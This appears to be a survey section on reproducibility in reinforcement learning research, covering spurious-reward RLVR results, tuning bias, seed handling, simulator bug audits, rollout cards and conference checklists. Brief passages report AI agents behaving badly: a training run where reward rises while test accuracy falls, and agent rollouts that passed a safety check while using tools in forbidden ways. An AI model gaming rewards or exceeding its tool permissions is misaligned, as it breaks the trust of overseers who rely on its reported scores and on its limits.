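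$$\mu\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\epsilon\le\rho\le1+\epsilon,\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\epsilon,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the average advantage when negative values count as zero.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes this token down. But clipping does push the token up if its probability falls below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the downward push starts at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, the model shifts toward what it was already likely to write.

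They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. On average, the runs without clipping did not improve, but some runs in which they simply switched it off reached high scores by chance. The other two ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which may explain why those models changed little.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with four algorithms. Its performance stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely, but changed dramatically under PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The researchers then tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

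Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived upper bounds on the effect of clipping and concluded that it gives the model no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the model's entropy, which makes its outputs more predictable, but lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had found such gains almost only in the Qwen2.5 family.

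All three groups find that clipped training can concentrate a model on its more likely outputs, which can help or hurt accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. If training makes it always choose the more likely answer, its success rate rises to 100%. If the wrong answer were the more likely one, the same training would reduce its success rate to zero.

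### Code, memory or familiarity

The remaining dispute is about why a Qwen model's more likely outputs would be good. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4 to about 59.5, which is nearly half of the reported gain.

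Starting every answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. The format reward stopped helping when Shao and colleagues gave it only for answers without Python, so even that gain did not come only from learning to put answers in boxes. But the incorrect reward worked as well on MATH-500 with this restriction as without it, so code cannot be the whole explanation. They present it as one example of a useful habit that training can strengthen, along with avoiding endless repetition.

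Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the model was trained on the test questions. When they prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and 53.6% of its continuations contained the right answer. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions.

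To see what happens without leaked questions, they generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Because the answers have many decimals, they gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the true value $b$:

$$r=1-0.5\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain.

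Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, not mathematical skill, explain the gains from random rewards. Their experiment does not fully separate these two explanations. A model's most likely answer to a ten-step calculation is often wrong, so reinforcing that answer would not help even if memory played no part in the MATH-500 result.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for tasks that a model had not memorized but could already do. They measured ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate is

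$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves a problem in only 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained with different rewards. The table includes two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test. Neither model could complete truncated questions from the Operation part, but both had high pass@k on that part.

| Model and test | High pass@k? | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
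|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | Yes | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, Logic | No | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | No | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

Random rewards improved scores on Operation, which showed no sign of leaked questions, and they helped both Llama and Qwen. Such gains therefore do not require leaked questions, although leaks may still contribute on MATH-500.

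But these results have the same weakness that Chandak and colleagues criticized in other papers, a starting score that is too low. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8 on MATH-500 here but 64.6 in the standardized test, which is higher than its score after training on random rewards. Its starting score on Operation may also be too low. A format reward alone raised that score by 10 points, so part of the 26-point gain from random rewards may also come from learning the format.

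### What 2026 work has settled

In the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, published in June 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested that RLVR was bringing out useful reasoning from pretraining and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to the clipping bias and state that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", but they still report the gain of 21.4 points. In the ICML 2026 version, they recommend random and other uninformative rewards as a control experiment.

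The role of memorization is less settled. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of Qwen that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model only learned to answer in the right format. The ICLR 2026 version of *Mirage or Method?* maintains that the gains depend on how well the model could already do the task.

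The evidence that correct rewards help is much stronger. In experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues, correct rewards improved both models on all 11 tests, including those on which random rewards did harm. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions the models could not have seen, while the gains from random and incorrect rewards largely vanished. Together with the gains that remained under standardized testing, these results are good evidence that RLVR can teach a model something, even though many papers have overstated how much.

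Measuring further progress may require new tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on benchmarks' training questions with models trained on the test questions themselves. The two groups scored nearly the same, so even a much better training method could score only slightly higher on those benchmarks.

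## Evaluation practices proposed in response

Better tests cannot fix a comparison in which the older method has bad settings or a bug, so researchers have also proposed changes to how people tune methods, write and check code, and report results. Some of these changes take a few hours of work, while others would multiply the amount of computing needed.

### Equal tuning and fresh seeds

As a minimum standard, Patterson and colleagues propose trying the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method. For example, if a method with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, a method with two can be tested at three values of one and two of the other, which also gives six combinations. When an automatic search program chooses the settings, every method gets the same number of trials, and every trial has the same length and number of seeds.

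Equal numbers do not remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy averages. If $\bar G_h$ is the average score of setting $h$ over a few runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big]\ \ge\ \max_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big].$$

Suppose a method has 100 equally good settings, each with a true average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between runs. A researcher who runs each setting ten times and reports the best average will get about 116. Patterson and colleagues simulated 1,000 such searches for DQN on Mountain Car, a simple control task, and about 96% of them overstated how well the best setting performed.

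The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one group of seeds and report its score on another. In the example, the fresh runs would average 100. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to the seed numbers used for tuning so that none recurs in the final runs. However, the tuning runs then do not count toward the final result. The search may also miss the best setting, and a narrow confidence interval around the chosen setting's score does not rule this out.

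Patterson and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a tuned score depends on which runs the researcher happened to get. A search over 50 settings with ten runs each takes 500 runs, so repeating it 100 times would take 50,000. Their method reuses the original 500 instead. For each setting, it draws ten runs from the existing ten, with repeats allowed, then picks the setting with the highest average, and it repeats this many times. This measures how much the winning score varies, but the winner's average still comes from the runs that made it win. In the invented example, that average would be about 122, even further from the true value than 116. Scoring the winner only on runs left out of the draw would avoid this problem.

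Tuning takes a lot of compute. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gave every pair of algorithm and dataset 200 trials, and says that many research groups cannot run that many. It also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases, so a result based on only a few settings may depend mainly on which ones were tried. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Most groups could not run 200 trials for language models. The agent-training run by Raoof and colleagues took about 1,100 GPU-hours, so 200 such runs would take about 220,000.

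Patterson and colleagues argue that a small budget does not excuse a bad experiment. They compare the situation to a laboratory that can afford only one rat, which would have to study something else. They also suggest two less resource-intensive ways to guard against unfair comparisons. Researchers can test on tasks for which the older method's creators already tuned it, or they can put their own method at a disadvantage, for example by giving it a smaller network. If the disadvantaged method still performs better, a fair comparison would probably show a larger lead.

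The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with DDPG on HalfCheetah, using five runs. Patterson and colleagues repeated this well-known comparison with 30 runs and at first got lower scores for SAC than the published ones. Several examples in the SAC code start with 10,000 random actions, which the paper does not mention, and the average came back up when Patterson and colleagues added them. They reproduced the narrow published spread only by keeping the best five of their 30 runs, although this does not prove that the published runs were selected the same way.

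They also found a probable bug in how one library handled time limits, which may have hurt DDPG's performance in the original experiment. With tuned settings and a different kind of exploration noise, DDPG performed competitively with SAC, and probably outperformed it when neither method started with random actions.

### One program and one switch

Even well-tuned programs can differ in many details besides the new idea. To test a new way of choosing stored experience, for example, Patterson and colleagues recommend adding it to DQN and comparing the result with plain DQN, then doing the same with A3C, another older method. Comparing the modified DQN with plain A3C would reveal little, because too much else differs. They also warn that settings chosen with a component in place may not suit the program without it. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of PPO by choosing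 the learning rate separately for each configuration.

The switch must also turn off every part of the new idea. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own program, which compares five agents that assign electric cars to charging stations in simulated Moroccan cities. One switch was supposed to turn a set of reward changes on and off, but one of them, a limit that kept rewards between −2 and 1, stayed on in both positions. They test for this by saving the old code's output and requiring the new code, with the switch off, to reproduce it bit for bit.

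Using the same seeds for both versions can make the comparison more precise. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the two versions on one seed, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If two algorithms' scores each have a standard deviation of 100 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 10,000, compared with 20,000 if the scores were uncorrelated, so half as many runs give the same precision.

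Comparing agents on the same seed works only if that seed gives them the same environment conditions. A larger network uses more random numbers for its starting weights, so if the agent and the environment share a random number generator, the environment will start in a different state than it would with a smaller network. Patterson and colleagues therefore give the agent and the environment separate generators.

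The charging program used one random number generator for both station breakdowns and the agents' random choices. Moumni and colleagues checked 42 pairs of runs with matching seeds, and in every pair the number of breakdowns differed in at least one episode. They then ran 56 new experiments to compare separate and shared generators. Separating the generators did not detectably change the conclusion of their earlier ablation, but with seven seeds per case they could have missed a small effect.

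### Tests for known errors

A unit test runs one piece of a program on an input whose correct output is known. It is an easy way to check how a program handles the end of an episode. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, there is no discounting, and time runs out when the value network predicts −50 for the next state. The correct training target is −1 − 50 = −51. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending uses −1, so it overvalues a state that is far from the goal. The test feeds in this step twice, first marked as a time limit and then as a real ending, and checks that the targets are −51 and −1, respectively.

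Moumni and colleagues wrote tests of this kind for the five faults they found, including the reward limit and the shared generator.

| Fault | Measured size | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The program counted a rejected car again every second | In one setup, 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars | Reject one car for several steps and check that the count rises by one |
| The program scaled a distance twice before using it in the reward | At most 1/10,000 of the intended size | Enter a known distance and check the size of the reward term |
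| The network received 13 inputs, not the documented 17 | Networks with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of saved situations | Compare the length of the state with the network's input size and the documentation |

The double scaling shows how easily such a fault goes unnoticed. In Rabat, a distance of 5,000 meters should have contributed 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 to the reward. But the program had already divided the distance by 6,500 for the network's input, so the distance contributed only 0.77/10,000, or about 0.00008. The program still ran without crashing, and the agent learned as if distance did not matter.

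Moumni and colleagues propose eight checks, each of which takes well under a day. They designed the checks around the first five faults, so those faults are not evidence that the checks work. In a later round of work on the same program, the checks exposed two new faults. One kept cars at a station after they had finished charging, so the station stayed exactly full for 585 episodes in a row. The checks missed three others, including one that made the program simulate all three traffic periods when the researchers had asked for one. Nobody has yet tried the checks on an independent program.

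Some failures can't be tested against a simple right answer, so researchers have to watch for symptoms during training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists symptoms of failing language-model runs and the first thing to check for each.

| Symptom | First check |
|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | Whether the answers in a group get different rewards, and whether the program reads them correctly |
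| Reward rises but test scores fall | Each part of the reward, and what the model actually does |
| Test scores cannot be reproduced | Number of test questions, sampling settings and answer reading |
| Outputs change after a speedup | How far the token probabilities have moved from those of the slower version |

In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test used 500. The advice comes from one person's experience with one or a few GPUs, so it is more a useful list of possible causes to check than a tested procedure.

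### Code, trained models and raw outputs

The audits of Q-Prop and of mixed-policy training depended on public code. NeurIPS began asking for code in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a mild policy that expected code only for accepted papers, and not until the final version was due. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

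Reviewers do not always read the code supplied with a paper. They reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, and that they had looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, there was no code but they wished they had it.

Opponents of the code-sharing policy told Pineau and colleagues that some data and software are confidential, that few people can afford to rerun large experiments, and that people who reuse code also copy its mistakes. The last objection is sound, since three PPO libraries that agree may all contain the same error. But it is a reason to write independent versions as well as release the original code.

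Papers often leave out details needed to replicate their results. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers without relying on their code, which succeeded for 63.5% of the results. The success rate was 85% when the papers' authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors with solid results may have been more willing to help, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

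Others can check a result by scoring the trained models or raw outputs again, whereas with only the code they would have to repeat the training. The dispute over low starting scores in mathematical reasoning lasted so long partly because critics did not have the trained models.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, studied how software for language-model agents handles failed attempts. A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, its tool use and what happened in response. An attempt can fail because the model did badly, but also because a server crashed or the grading program could not read the answer. They audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped rollouts next to the score.

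Thirty-one repositories dropped failures without a visible count, 11 mixed them into the score, and nine recorded them elsewhere. (The total is 51 because one repository used two methods.) The audit covers software, not papers, so some researchers may have counted failures themselves and reported them.

How an evaluation program treats failures can change a comparison. SWE-agent and Agentless both used the same version of GPT-4o to fix software bugs. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if these tasks count as unsolved and by 13.3 if they are left out. On another benchmark, changing the grading rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

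Whether a failed grading attempt counts as zero or as missing can also affect training. When a reward function crashes, the training library Verifiers records a reward of zero, while TRL marks the reward as missing. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, without division by the standard deviation, gives eight correct answers, each worth a reward of 1, and the grader crashes on one. If the crash is recorded as zero, the average reward is 7/8 and that correct answer gets an advantage of −0.875, so the model learns to avoid it. If the program leaves the missing reward out, all the advantages are zero, as they would be without the crash.

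Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the full record of every attempt, the rules used to score them, and a list of what each score left out. Researchers can also use these records to answer questions that the original researchers did not ask. In one public dataset, 4,855 responses had passed a check for safe text, but in 1,002 of them the agent had used a tool in a forbidden way.

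Researchers who use the cards can still choose a measure that makes their results look better, and privacy or licensing can prevent full release. The examples also come from projects that had already kept unusually good records. Still, counting failures takes almost no effort, so leaving out the count is hard to justify.

### Checklists

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in the same year as its code policy. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reproduces the current rules, under which the conference rejects papers that omit the checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add one or two sentences of explanation, which reviewers can see.

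Two checklist questions are whether the paper specifies all training details, including how the authors chose the hyperparameters, and whether it reports suitable error bars. *CIG* (2026) answered yes to both with five seeds, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did so with ten. Neither paper's explanation mentions how the hyperparameters were chosen, and the error-bar question sets no minimum number of runs. A weak comparison can therefore satisfy the checklist as long as the paper describes it.

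The best evidence on how carefully authors fill in such forms comes from EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analyzed 73,922 answers from papers accepted there in 2025. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor or in bad faith, many of them very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, answers contradicted one another.

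An earlier study of 10,405 submissions found that papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may earn more "yes" answers, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes" whatever they did. Some authors gave the same answer to every question. These figures cover only how authors fill in the checklist, so they do not show whether papers with a checklist are easier to reproduce, which is the effect that matters most.

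According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who made up the results could fill it in just as easily. An AI assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 had the same weakness. It compared authors' checklist answers with the text of their papers, so it could confirm that a paper claimed to report error bars but not that the runs had taken place.

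An AI assistant that read only the papers could not have found the DeepSpeed bug or Q-Prop's one-sided division, because both were visible only in the code. An AI agent that ran the code could in principle do much more, since many tests for known errors are mechanical. Its reports would still need checking, because a test can pass for the wrong reason.

### What papers actually report

Researchers have adopted these practices unevenly. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security and found that 21 reported all their hyperparameters, 24 reported some, and 21 reported none. Readers need these values to judge whether the tuning was fair.

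Moumni and colleagues compared ten earlier works, chosen to represent both charging research and studies of method. Five reported seeds or uncertainty, and only one, the guide by Patterson and colleagues, addressed the use of separate random numbers for the agent and the environment. The sample is small and includes works that ran no experiments of this kind, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

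Statistical reporting has improved in at least some papers. *CIG* uses the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals that Agarwal and colleagues recommended, and describes them as the accepted standard. Adding seeds is harder than changing the statistics because each seed requires another training run, and *CIG* still uses five, the most that Henderson and colleagues found in any paper they reviewed in 2017.

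### Fewer contests, more experiments on causes

In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) doubt that more rigorous benchmarking is computationally feasible. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks, treated the results as ground truth, and then simulated experiments with fewer runs. Bootstrap intervals were unreliable below about 100 seeds per task. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more seeds per task when they weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could rank first just because the weights favored it. At 1,000 seeds, comparing all eight algorithms on the 14 tasks would take 112,000 training runs.

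Agarwal and colleagues had found that about ten runs per game were enough for reasonable intervals on Atari 100k. Jordan and colleagues instead wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and they averaged over all scores, including extreme ones. Their estimate also applies to close comparisons, which papers most often have to decide, while identifying a clear winner takes far fewer runs.

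Their main objection, which would remain even if computing were free, is that a benchmark comparison can show which program scored higher but not why. They want researchers to rely more on what they call scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how a method works. Of 144 NeurIPS papers from 2022 that were not mainly theoretical, 131 compared scores on benchmarks, 73 included ablations and 51 included scientific testing.

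One of their own examples concerns exploration. An agent moves through a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. One method adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions,

$$\tilde r=r+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\eta(s,a)}},$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Another method starts more episodes in states that the agent has rarely visited. Jordan and colleagues asked whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states it often visits. They measured how far each policy's value function was from the best possible one, over 100 runs. Changing the starting states improved the policy across more of the grid, but no method came close to the best values. A table of final scores would have shown neither result.

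Such experiments can also work when a researcher can do only one long run. Jordan and colleagues suggest saving a copy of the agent partway through, changing the agent's exploration method, training it briefly, and measuring the effect, then returning to the saved copy to try another method.

As a thorough example, they cite Tucker and colleagues, who tested the explanation for the gains from action-dependent baselines without having to rank the methods. But an experiment that tests why a method works needs correct code as much as one that ranks methods, as the mistaken variance measurements for LAX showed.

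A result from a four-room grid may also fail to carry over to a deep network. Jordan and colleagues would therefore keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside the controlled setting, but make weaker claims about which method is best. The choice of benchmark still matters for this check. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) uses the Hopper robot to argue that researchers do not yet know what their standard tasks represent, which makes it hard to say which other tasks a good score should apply to.
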